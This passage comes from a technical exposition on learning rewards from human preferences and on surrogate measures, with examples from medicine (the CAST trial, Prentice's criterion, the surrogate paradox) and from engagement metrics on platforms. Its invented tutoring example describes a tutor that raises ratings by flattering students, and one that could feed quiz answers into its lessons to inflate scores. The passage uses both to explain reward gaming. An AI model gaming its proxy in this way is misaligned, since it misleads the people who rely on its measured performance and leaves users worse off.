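Except under some unusual distributions, disagreement does not distort the ranking when each person's departures from the average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions vary far more about it than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. In their model, each label records only which answer a person prefers, not by how much.

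Further assumptions can get around this theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a method that provably converges to the direction of average utility under conditions on how preferences vary. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, many repetitions of each comparison would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. Pooling single choices from many people loses this information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, a broad class of standard estimators cannot consistently measure how much reward differences vary between annotators. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the distribution of preferences in a mixed population requires rankings of at least three answers.

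A designer could target average utility, but might prefer a separate reward for each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone has to choose the target before collecting the data, because different targets require different records.

Designers can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. With one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for the two combined.

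Mixing the two objectives also made a standard reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model preferred that answer 3.7% of the time when trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% of the time when trained on both kinds of label. In one of the new models, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, so that disagreement counted against it, reduced the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

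### When the model of human choice is wrong

Inferring reward differences from choice frequencies relied on the Bradley-Terry formula. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that every reward-learning method contains a model like this of the person who produces the data. The consequences of a wrong model are clearest in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their actions instead of their labels.

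*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares three common models of how people choose actions. The optimality model assumes people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward a person can expect after taking it. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The causal entropy model assumes people balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied.

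The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But it ranks all the other policies correctly only if the sole mistake is in β, and the causal entropy model ranks policies correctly only if the sole mistake is in the weight on variety. The full ranking matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy.

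Under any of the three models, a mistake about how people discount the future can lead an algorithm to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person counts a reward one step away at 0.90 of its value and takes a direct route worth 1 instead of a two-step detour worth 0. An algorithm that assumes a discount of 0.91 can explain this choice with a reward of 910 for the first step of the detour and −1,000 for the second, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. With the person's real discount, these rewards make the detour worth 910 − 900 = 10, so a system that optimised them would take the detour.

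A mistake about the environment can do the same. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to step right may go straight or slide diagonally up or down, each a third of the time. The average reward is 1 if each movement earns 1, and also if going straight earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. An observer watching someone steer the robot there cannot tell these two reward functions apart, although stepping right on a dry floor would earn 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

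*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors using a distance between two rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. These models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any mistake about the discount or the environment, however small.

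Slight errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. A person with a very weak preference for A over B behaves almost exactly like one with a very weak preference for B over A, though their rewards are opposites. Requiring the reward to have a certain overall size does not solve this problem.

These are worst cases. The detour needed rewards of around 1,000 to explain a preference worth 1, and an algorithm that favours small rewards would be unlikely to produce them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some failures, provided the true reward is among those that remain. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models did cause large errors, but better models reduced them.

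The discount doesn't matter when someone compares two short answers, but it does when people judge long conversations or an agent's work over many steps. A wrong β matters for short answers too if β varies between comparisons. If labellers read short answers carefully and skim long ones, the same gap in quality will produce a large learned difference between short answers and a small one between long answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore adjusts β for each response.

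Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not work in general, because a choice of A fits both someone who prefers A and chooses well and someone who prefers B and chooses badly. Preferences are also hard to infer from people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero, their behaviour reveals their preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions.

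### A checklist for collecting preferences

1. Decide whose preferences the reward should represent, and whether the target is an average, a separate reward for each group or something else. Recruit graders to match.
2. Collect prompts from the kinds of people who will use the system, and record who wrote each one.
3. Assign prompts to graders at random. If only the writer can tell whether an answer met their need, let writers grade their own prompts but send a random share to other people as well.
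4. Make sure that every group of graders judges every type of prompt. Record each grader's identity, relevant expertise and instructions, with their consent.
5. Randomise which answer appears on the left and the order of the tasks. Log the time of day and the length of the shift.
6. List the features that the policy will be able to change, such as length, tone, confidence and correctness. Check how strongly the gaps in these features are correlated across pairs, and add pairs in which they conflict, such as a short complete answer against a long incomplete one.
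7. Choose the pool of competing answers deliberately and keep a record of it, because the learned ranking depends on it.
8. Spend most of the budget on uncertain comparisons with large differences in features. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), so one that splits graders evenly is worth about five times as much as one that 95% of them would decide the same way.
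9. Repeat some comparisons with the same grader, and ask for some rankings of three or more answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets was biased in a particular direction, so averaging over more people would not remove it.
10. Ask some graders for their reasons, which can reveal an objective that the designers did not know about.
11. Where an outcome arrives later, link it to the label. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes this for doctors who override an AI system's advice, and warns that the comparison needs adjustment for differences between the patients whose doctors accepted the advice and those whose doctors did not.

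## When an early measure can stand in for a late outcome

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Regulators therefore licensed drugs that suppressed these beats. Suppression served as a surrogate, a proxy used to judge an action's effect on an outcome that is slow or costly to observe. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, also saved lives.

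The researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the drugs and 743 to a placebo. They chose only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug, so the surrogate predicted a benefit for everyone in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial stopped early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high. The drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, a slower signal can circle back and start a new, fatal rhythm.

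### Four graphs of failure

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four causal graphs of how a surrogate can fail. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets compares them with the ideal case, in which the disease affects the outcome only through the surrogate and the treatment acts on that path. The examples in the table come from the National Academies' *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*.

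| Graph | Causal structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome | Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 immune cells are less likely to infect their babies, but raising the count with a drug does not change the risk |
| B | The disease has several paths to the outcome, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | An antibiotic clears resistant bacteria from the gut, but the same bacteria may survive on the skin |
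| C | The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Gamma-interferon cut serious infections by 70% in children with an immune disorder, but did not change the measured killing of bacteria |
| D | The treatment also affects the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease | The drugs in CAST suppressed irregular beats and caused fatal ones |

Doctors nearly missed the benefit of gamma-interferon. They had planned to judge it only by the killing of bacteria, because they did not want to give half the children placebo injections three times a week for a year.

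### Perfect correlation and Prentice's criterion

A surrogate can predict the outcome equally well in treated and untreated patients and still wrongly predict the treatment's effect on that outcome. Fleming's talk describes a trial of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, in patients with kidney failure. In both the standard-dose and high-dose groups, patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points, which suggested it would reduce deaths by at least 25%. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher in the high-dose group, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

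Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that even a perfect correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a measure a valid surrogate. If surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial, each group's patients lie on a straight line, but the two lines may differ. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people on placebo develop adenomas (growths in the bowel), and a tenth of the growths become cancers, for a total of 40. A drug prevents many harmless adenomas, so only 300 of 1,000 treated people develop growths, but it makes the remaining growths more dangerous, and a fifth of them become cancers, for a total of 60. Baker and Kramer point to a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, in which fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade.

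In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules this out. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Prentice's criterion requires that once S is known, T gives no further information about Y:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The criterion requires the two lines in Baker and Kramer's picture to coincide. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, note that a statistical test of the criterion can rule out a surrogate but cannot validate one, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

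The criterion is also misleading when surrogate and outcome share a cause. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1, and general health U affects both surrogate and outcome:

S = T + U + noise,

Y = S + U.

Let U and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The treatment affects Y only through S, so its effect on Y is exactly 1. But a treated patient with a given S needed less good health to reach it than an untreated patient with the same S. The average of U among patients with given values of S and T is (S − T)/2, so

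E[Y | S, T] = 1.5S − 0.5T.

Treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same value of S, so the criterion fails even though the treatment affects Y only through S. Someone who learned from untreated patients that Y rises by 1.5 per unit of S would overestimate the treatment's benefit by 50%.

Suppose the treatment also raises Y directly by 0.5. The two terms in T cancel, leaving E[Y | S, T] = 1.5S, so the criterion holds even though part of the effect bypasses the surrogate. The prediction of 1.5 is now correct for this treatment, but it would be wrong for another that raised S by the same amount without the direct effect on Y. A surrogate that satisfies Prentice's criterion for one treatment may therefore fail it for another.

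### Three forms of the surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate measure associated with better outcomes, yet harms the outcome itself. MacCormick and colleagues report three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the risk of this: whether the treatment harms the outcome by another route, whether a common cause explains the association between surrogate and outcome, and whether the people whose surrogate the treatment changes differ from those who benefit from that change.

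Suppose a treatment raises the early measure S by a, and each unit of S raises the late outcome Y by b. If the treatment also lowers Y by d through a path that bypasses S, its total effect on Y is ab − d, which is negative whenever d is greater than ab, however strong the link between S and Y. The drugs in CAST are the standard example.

With confounding, the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose S = U + T and Y = 2U − S, where U is the confounder. Among untreated people, S and Y both equal U, so those with a higher surrogate have a better outcome. But this is only because U raises both, and raising S without changing U makes the outcome worse. The treatment does exactly this, raising S by 1 and so lowering Y by 1.

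The surrogate paradox can arise even if the treatment raises the surrogate on average and raising the surrogate causes the outcome to improve on average.

| | Treatment's effect on the surrogate | Effect on the outcome of one unit of surrogate | Treatment's effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second group | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −3 |

One randomised experiment on the treatment and another on the surrogate would each find an effect of +1. Multiplying the two would predict a benefit of 1, but the treatment lowers the outcome by 3 for everyone. Statisticians call this a failure of transitivity. If a is a person's change in the surrogate and b the effect of each unit on that person's outcome, then

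E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

Here the covariance is −4, so the average effect is 1 − 4 = −3.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a version with probabilities. In 70% of an invented population of patients, a heart drug raises the chance of suppressing irregular beats from 2% to 99%, but suppression raises their survival only from 98% to 99%. In the other 30%, the drug lowers the chance of suppression from 98% to 79%, and suppression raises survival from 0% to 98%. On average, the drug raises suppression by 62 percentage points and suppression raises survival by 30 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

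The same thing could happen to a streaming service. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers watch much more and those close to cancelling watch slightly less. Average viewing rises, but more people cancel.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions together guarantee that a treatment does not harm the average outcome. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) states them in terms of averages. Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated people whose surrogate has value s, and μ₀(s) the same average for untreated people.

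- Rising outcome: μ₀(s) and μ₁(s) never fall as s increases.
- Upward shift: for every value s, the share of people with a surrogate above s is at least as large with treatment as without.
- No residual harm: μ₁(s) is at least μ₀(s) for every s.

To prove that these suffice, write S₁ and S₀ for the surrogate with and without treatment. The average outcome with treatment is E[μ₁(S₁)]. Because there is no residual harm, μ₁ is at least as high as μ₀ at each treated person's surrogate value, so

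E[μ₁(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₁)].

Now rank the treated and the untreated by their surrogate and pair people of equal rank, the median with the median and so on. By the upward shift, the treated member of each pair has at least as high a surrogate. By the rising outcome, μ₀ is at least as high at that value. Averaging over all the pairs gives

E[μ₀(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₀)],

and the right-hand side is the average outcome without treatment. The treatment therefore does no harm on average.

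The proof uses the whole distribution of the surrogate, S, because a rise in its average does not guarantee a rise in the average outcome. Suppose every untreated patient has S = 2, while half the treated patients have S = 0 and half have S = 5. Suppose also that the outcome equals S, capped at 2. The treatment then raises the average surrogate from 2 to 2.5 but lowers the average outcome from 2 to 1. Prentice's criterion holds, since S alone determines the outcome, but the treatment does not shift the whole distribution of S upward.

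In the tutoring example, the surrogate is the rating and the outcome is what students learn. Within each group, students who give higher ratings have learned more, so the outcome rises with the surrogate. Flattery adds 1 to every rating, so it shifts the surrogate upward. But the average learning of students who give the rating R and receive the amount of flattery f is

0.8(R − f) − 0.5f = 0.8R − 1.3f.

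If two students give the same rating, but one received one unit of flattery and the other received none, the flattered student has learned 1.3 less on average. This breaks the condition of no residual harm. Flattery directly reduces learning by 0.5, and the other 0.8 arises because the flattered student is less motivated on average. For better explanations, q, average learning at a given rating R is 0.8R + 0.8q, so all three conditions hold. A company that tested ratings only on better explanations would therefore conclude that they are a safe surrogate.

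The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if flattery did not affect learning, flattered students would have learned 0.8 less than unflattered students with the same ratings, so the condition would fail.

A new trial that records only the surrogate can be used to check the upward shift but not the other two conditions. In the example with two groups, if everyone's surrogate starts at 0, the treatment lowers it to −1 for half of them, and the trial data would show that the upward shift fails. But if the first group starts at 0 and the second at 1, the treatment changes these values to 3 and 0. The distribution then shifts upward, and the surrogate data show no sign of a problem.

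Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change from an old study to a new one for the treatment to do harm. Their method generates many curves that deviate from the old ones within set limits, and calculates the treatment's effect under each. Suppose the tutoring company finds a new technique that raises ratings by 1. The curve for untreated students predicts 0.8 more learning, so the technique does harm only if learning at equal ratings falls by more than 0.8. The method shows how large a fall would do harm, but the company must still judge whether one is likely. It might think so large a fall unlikely, but flattery causes a fall of 1.3.

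Yin and colleagues give a stricter test for binary surrogates and outcomes, which applies when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The test rules out the paradox only if setting the surrogate improves the outcome by more than a threshold, which depends on the outcomes of untreated people in an old study and the surrogates of treated people in the new one. For the invented heart drug, the threshold is 0.37 and the actual effect of suppression on survival is 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. An analyst who knew only that the effect was positive would not have been warned of this risk.

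### The surrogate index

A single early measure seldom carries the whole effect of a treatment, so economists combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. An experiment records the treatment and the early measures but not the late outcome. A separate body of observational records has the early measures and the late outcome but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the observational records among people with given early measures S and background characteristics X,

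μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated with the untreated. In a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's regression coefficient and adding up the products.

The result equals the treatment's effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness in the experiment, which holds if the researchers assign the treatment at random. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early measures together, given the background characteristics. The third is comparability, which means that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both sets of data.

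Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that ran as a randomised experiment in four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside, and hid who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. An index built from the first six quarters of employment gave an estimate close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The standard error is smaller because the index leaves out variation in the late outcome that the early measures don't predict. But the standard error doesn't include bias from false assumptions, so even a narrow confidence interval can be centred on the wrong value.

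More early measures do not always improve an index. Suppose the tutoring company adds a quiz after each lesson, whose score equals true learning plus an independent error with variance 0.25. Fitted to the old tutor's logs, the index is

0.29 × rating + 0.64 × quiz score.

One unit of flattery raises the rating by 1 and lowers the quiz score by 0.5. The index falls by only 0.04, while learning falls by 0.5. An index that used only the quiz score would give it a weight of 0.83 and would fall by 0.42. Adding the rating makes the index better at predicting which students in the logs learned most, because ratings reflect motivation, but much worse at measuring the harm of flattery.

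*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy requires two assumptions. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, and no unobserved cause may affect both those measures and the late outcome. Adding more early measures makes only the first assumption more plausible. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an index for data with this kind of unobserved confounding.

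### Learning from many past experiments

Another approach is to check whether, across past trials, treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish individual-level surrogates, which correlate with the outcome across people, from trial-level surrogates, for which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. In the kidney trial, hematocrit was an individual-level surrogate but not a trial-level one. Fleming's talk describes a surrogate that succeeded, cancer recurrence in 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence improved survival in proportion. But Fleming remarked that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least", and in this disease recurrence comes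 so close to death that measuring it instead of survival saves little time.

Hughes and colleagues recommend judging a surrogate by its prediction interval, the range of errors to expect in the next trial. A confidence interval covers only the average error across trials. Suppose that over 18 trials a surrogate's error averages zero with a standard error of 0.02, while the true error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.04, and the 95% prediction interval is about ±0.22. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) combines this approach with the previous one by checking an estimated index across trials as if it were a single surrogate.

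Online platforms run far more experiments than medicine does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. The participants agreed that a change which helps in the short run seldom harms in the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Two months is still short, though. Platforms also usually end experiments early when a change has a large effect in either direction, so the experiments that run longer are not a representative sample.

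Most known reversals involve changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed several quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, and watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Designers also most need a surrogate for welfare when they evaluate these changes, because the changes trade immediate appeal against lasting value.

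Learning from past experiments has a statistical trap. It seems natural to plot each experiment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate and fit a line. But if one group happens to contain more motivated students, both its ratings and its learning will be higher, even if the treatment did nothing. Suppose the tutoring company has run many experiments with 100 students in each group, and each changed the amount of flattery slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true slope is −0.5. Chance differences between groups add 0.025 to the variance of the rating effects and 0.02 to their covariance with the learning effects, so the fitted slope is

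(−0.5 × 0.01 + 0.02) / (0.01 + 0.025) = 0.43.

The slope has the wrong sign, and running more experiments of the same size would not correct it. With 10,000 students in each group, the slope would be −0.47. Without enlarging the experiments, the analyst can correct the slope by splitting each experiment at random into halves. The analyst takes the covariance between the rating effects in one half and the learning effects in the other, and divides it by the covariance between the rating effects in the two halves. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so they drop out of both covariances as the number of experiments grows, and the slope approaches −0.005/0.01 = −0.5.

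Bibaut and colleagues extend this idea to surrogates that share unobserved causes with the outcome and carry only part of the treatment's effect on it. They use past experiments to learn a function h of the early measures whose average equals the average outcome in every experimental group. Under their assumptions, the average of h also equals the average outcome under a new treatment. They assume that any effect that bypasses the surrogates also changes other early measures, and that past experiments varied enough to distinguish these changes. They also rule out the failure of transitivity in which the treatment improves the surrogate in some people but a better surrogate helps different people.

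For the tutor, the method gives a very different index from the one fitted to the logs. Let a and b be the weights on rating and quiz score. Past experiments with explanations give the equation 0.25a + b = 1, and experiments with flattery give a − 0.5b = −0.5. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the company should ignore ratings. If it had only the experiments with explanations, many pairs of weights would fit, including a = 4 and b = 0, which would reward flattery heavily. Sigerson and colleagues likewise note that an index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, and few organisations have that many.

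### Plug-in and robust surrogates

Researchers must fix a clinical trial's endpoint before the trial begins. The surrogate index is unsuitable because it depends on patients' pre-treatment characteristics, which regulators generally do not accept in an endpoint. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) look instead for a function f(S) of the early measures alone that can replace the outcome in an ordinary analysis.

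Matching the average effect on the outcome is too weak a goal. Almost any variable that the treatment affects will match it after rescaling. A rating multiplied by −0.5 reproduces the effect of flattery on learning perfectly, for example, and would condemn good explanations. Margueritte and colleagues therefore choose f to make its effect as close as possible to the outcome's effect for each kind of patient x, by minimising

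E[(τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X))²],

where τ_Y(x) and τ_f(x) are the average effects of the treatment on the outcome and on f(S). In synthetic and real data, their version that simulates each patient's surrogates with and without treatment predicted the effect on the outcome better than established methods. It still assumes surrogacy and comparability, and a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome can make a perfect plug-in surrogate impossible.

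No experiment, however large, can show whether a treatment improved the outcome in the same people whose surrogate it improved, because nobody can be observed both with and without the treatment. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a range of possible links between each person's results with and without treatment. They choose the transformation of the surrogate that explains the most variation in individual treatment effects in the worst of these cases. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate and outcome move in opposite directions, the transformation shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the surrogate. This caution means that the method also discards some useful predictions. One application uses the change in kidney function over 18 months to stand in for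 the change over two years, and a strong link was plausible from the start because the two periods differ by only six months.

The assumptions behind all these methods differ in what it would take to test them.

| Assumption | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Treatment does not depend on how people would respond | None needed if the researchers randomise |
| Treatment shifts the surrogate upward | The new trial's surrogate data |
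| Outcome rises with the surrogate | A study that also records the outcome |
| Treated people do no worse at equal surrogate values | A study of the same treatment that records the outcome |
| Early measures predict the outcome equally well in both populations | Outcome records from both populations |
| Surrogacy, when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other the treatment | No test with those two datasets |
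| The same individuals gain in surrogate and outcome | No possible experiment |

### New treatments and new levers

A test on past treatments supports a surrogate only for treatments that work in a similar way. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol and reduce deaths from heart disease. Baker and Kramer recount that hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, and that doctors long assumed it protected women's hearts, until a randomised trial found that it caused more heart disease. The drug torcetrapib improved two kinds of cholesterol, but its trial ended early because more of the patients taking it died. In discussion after his talk, Fleming agreed that success with many different kinds of treatment would strengthen the case for a surrogate, but pointed out that cholesterol had seemed to have such support before torcetrapib.

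Evidence of harm in one group of patients does not automatically apply to another either. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied CAST too widely, since most of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous month and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. In one later comparison of patients with stable heart disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of similar patients on another class of drugs. That study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. But the harm in CAST probably depended on heart muscle being short of blood, which is a causal reason to expect a different result where blood flow is good.

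Platforms face the same problem whenever they introduce a new kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that an index works only within one class of experiments, so one built from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking of posts. One participant described how a team could make a surrogate unreliable by optimizing for it. Past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team then sends every user a notification every seven days, it will raise day-7 activity without creating the habits that made it predictive.

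An optimiser is built to search for such levers. The index that the tutoring company learned from its experiments puts all the weight on the quiz. It gives the right answer for explanations, flattery and even motivation, which no past experiment changed. It would fail if the tutor began to work the quiz answers into its lessons, because scores would rise without any gain in learning. None of the company's past experiments would have included a tutor that did this.

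## Inferring welfare that is never measured directly

The tutoring company could test what its students had learned, but a video platform or chatbot company usually records only clicks, time spent and approval, not whether people are better off. Without some record of that outcome, it cannot check the conditions for a good surrogate. It can still assume how one kind of behaviour relates to welfare and use that assumption to interpret other behaviour, but its conclusions then depend on the assumption being correct.

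### Why engagement can rise as utility falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want. In their example, a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in their model aims to make users happy but can observe only engagement, the number of items a user consumes in a session.

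Each user has two ways of deciding. System 2 is reflective, and the model counts its utility as the user's true utility. System 1 is impulsive. When an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants more.
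- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.
- W, the outside option, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, system 1 keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and cost W each. The average session length T and utility S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

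S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform, and stays away if S would be negative. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Engagement triples while utility falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. A longer span would also lengthen sessions, but it would raise utility, and the platform cannot distinguish the two cases using only behaviour within sessions. The platform can also miss improvements in content, because raising v makes the user happier but does not change T if the user was already visiting.

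Moreish content can sometimes be better for users, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If v = 3 + 2p in this example, utility rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Engagement can also be a misleading guide to utility when nothing is moreish. People watch five videos in a long instructional series with q = 0.8 and v = 1.5, for a utility of 2.5, but two in a short series with q = 0.5 and v = 3, for a utility of 4.

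Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value. Maximising engagement is therefore nearly optimal when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The model takes users' tastes as fixed, so it does not cover systems that change what users want.

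### What people give up in order to visit

Since system 2 decides whether to visit, visits contain information that behaviour within a session lacks. The formula for utility can be rewritten as

S = v/(1 − q) − WT,

which is the total value of a session minus the value of the time it takes. If sessions get longer without becoming more valuable, the people with the best alternatives leave first. If everyone had the same outside option, nobody would leave until everybody did, and the platform would have no warning.

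Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the population, q = 0.5 and v = 1 + 0.7p. Their formulas give these figures:

| Moreishness p | Items per session, visitors only | Share of people who visit | Items per person, everyone | Average utility, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 100% | 2.33 | 0.60 |
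| 0.5 | 3.00 | 80% | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | 22% | 1.10 | 0.06 |

A platform that studies only its visitors will see sessions get longer with each row of the table. Average utility starts to fall at about p = 0.27. The share of people who visit starts to fall at about p = 0.29, but total consumption keeps rising until about p = 0.40, so the share who visit gives an earlier warning of falling utility.

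The platform can also ask people how many items they meant to consume. In the earlier example with p = 0.75, they wanted two and consumed five. The gap of three equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can solve for p. Minimising this gap would be a mistake, because the gap is also zero when nobody visits. The platform could also suggest breaks. If many people leave at a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

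Users can also signal what they want through their choices. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a follow-up to this model, someone who wants calm music while working can steer a recommender by refusing catchier songs, but they lose some of the enjoyment each refused song would have given.

Visits reveal utility only if people choose them deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site can draw someone in before they engage system 2, their deliberate thinking. Platforms that measure long-term success by return visits also face confounding. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that several shallow signals, including some clicks, were associated with more return visits. After controlling for how much content each user had seen, these signals were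 associated with fewer return visits, while saving items was still associated with more. This helps predict who will come back, but doesn't show whether coming back is good for them.

### Anchoring value to one signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a latent (unobserved) variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Clicks, replies and other behaviours are evidence about V, and the aim is to calculate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. A recommender can then optimise that probability instead of engagement.

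The designer first draws a graph with arrows from value (V) to the behaviours it affects, and from each behaviour to any others it affects, then chooses an anchor A, a behaviour whose relation to value is assumed known. For notifications on Twitter, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on something they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. The anchor must depend on value whatever else the user has done, and it must not affect the other behaviours. Once someone has used the anchor, their earlier behaviour must add no information about value.

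For any combination b of the other behaviours,

P(A = 1, b) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) P(b, V = 1),

and the same holds with A = 0. If the analyst knows how often people use the anchor on valued and on worthless items, these two equations determine the two unknowns, P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1). A simplified example with invented numbers shows the steps.

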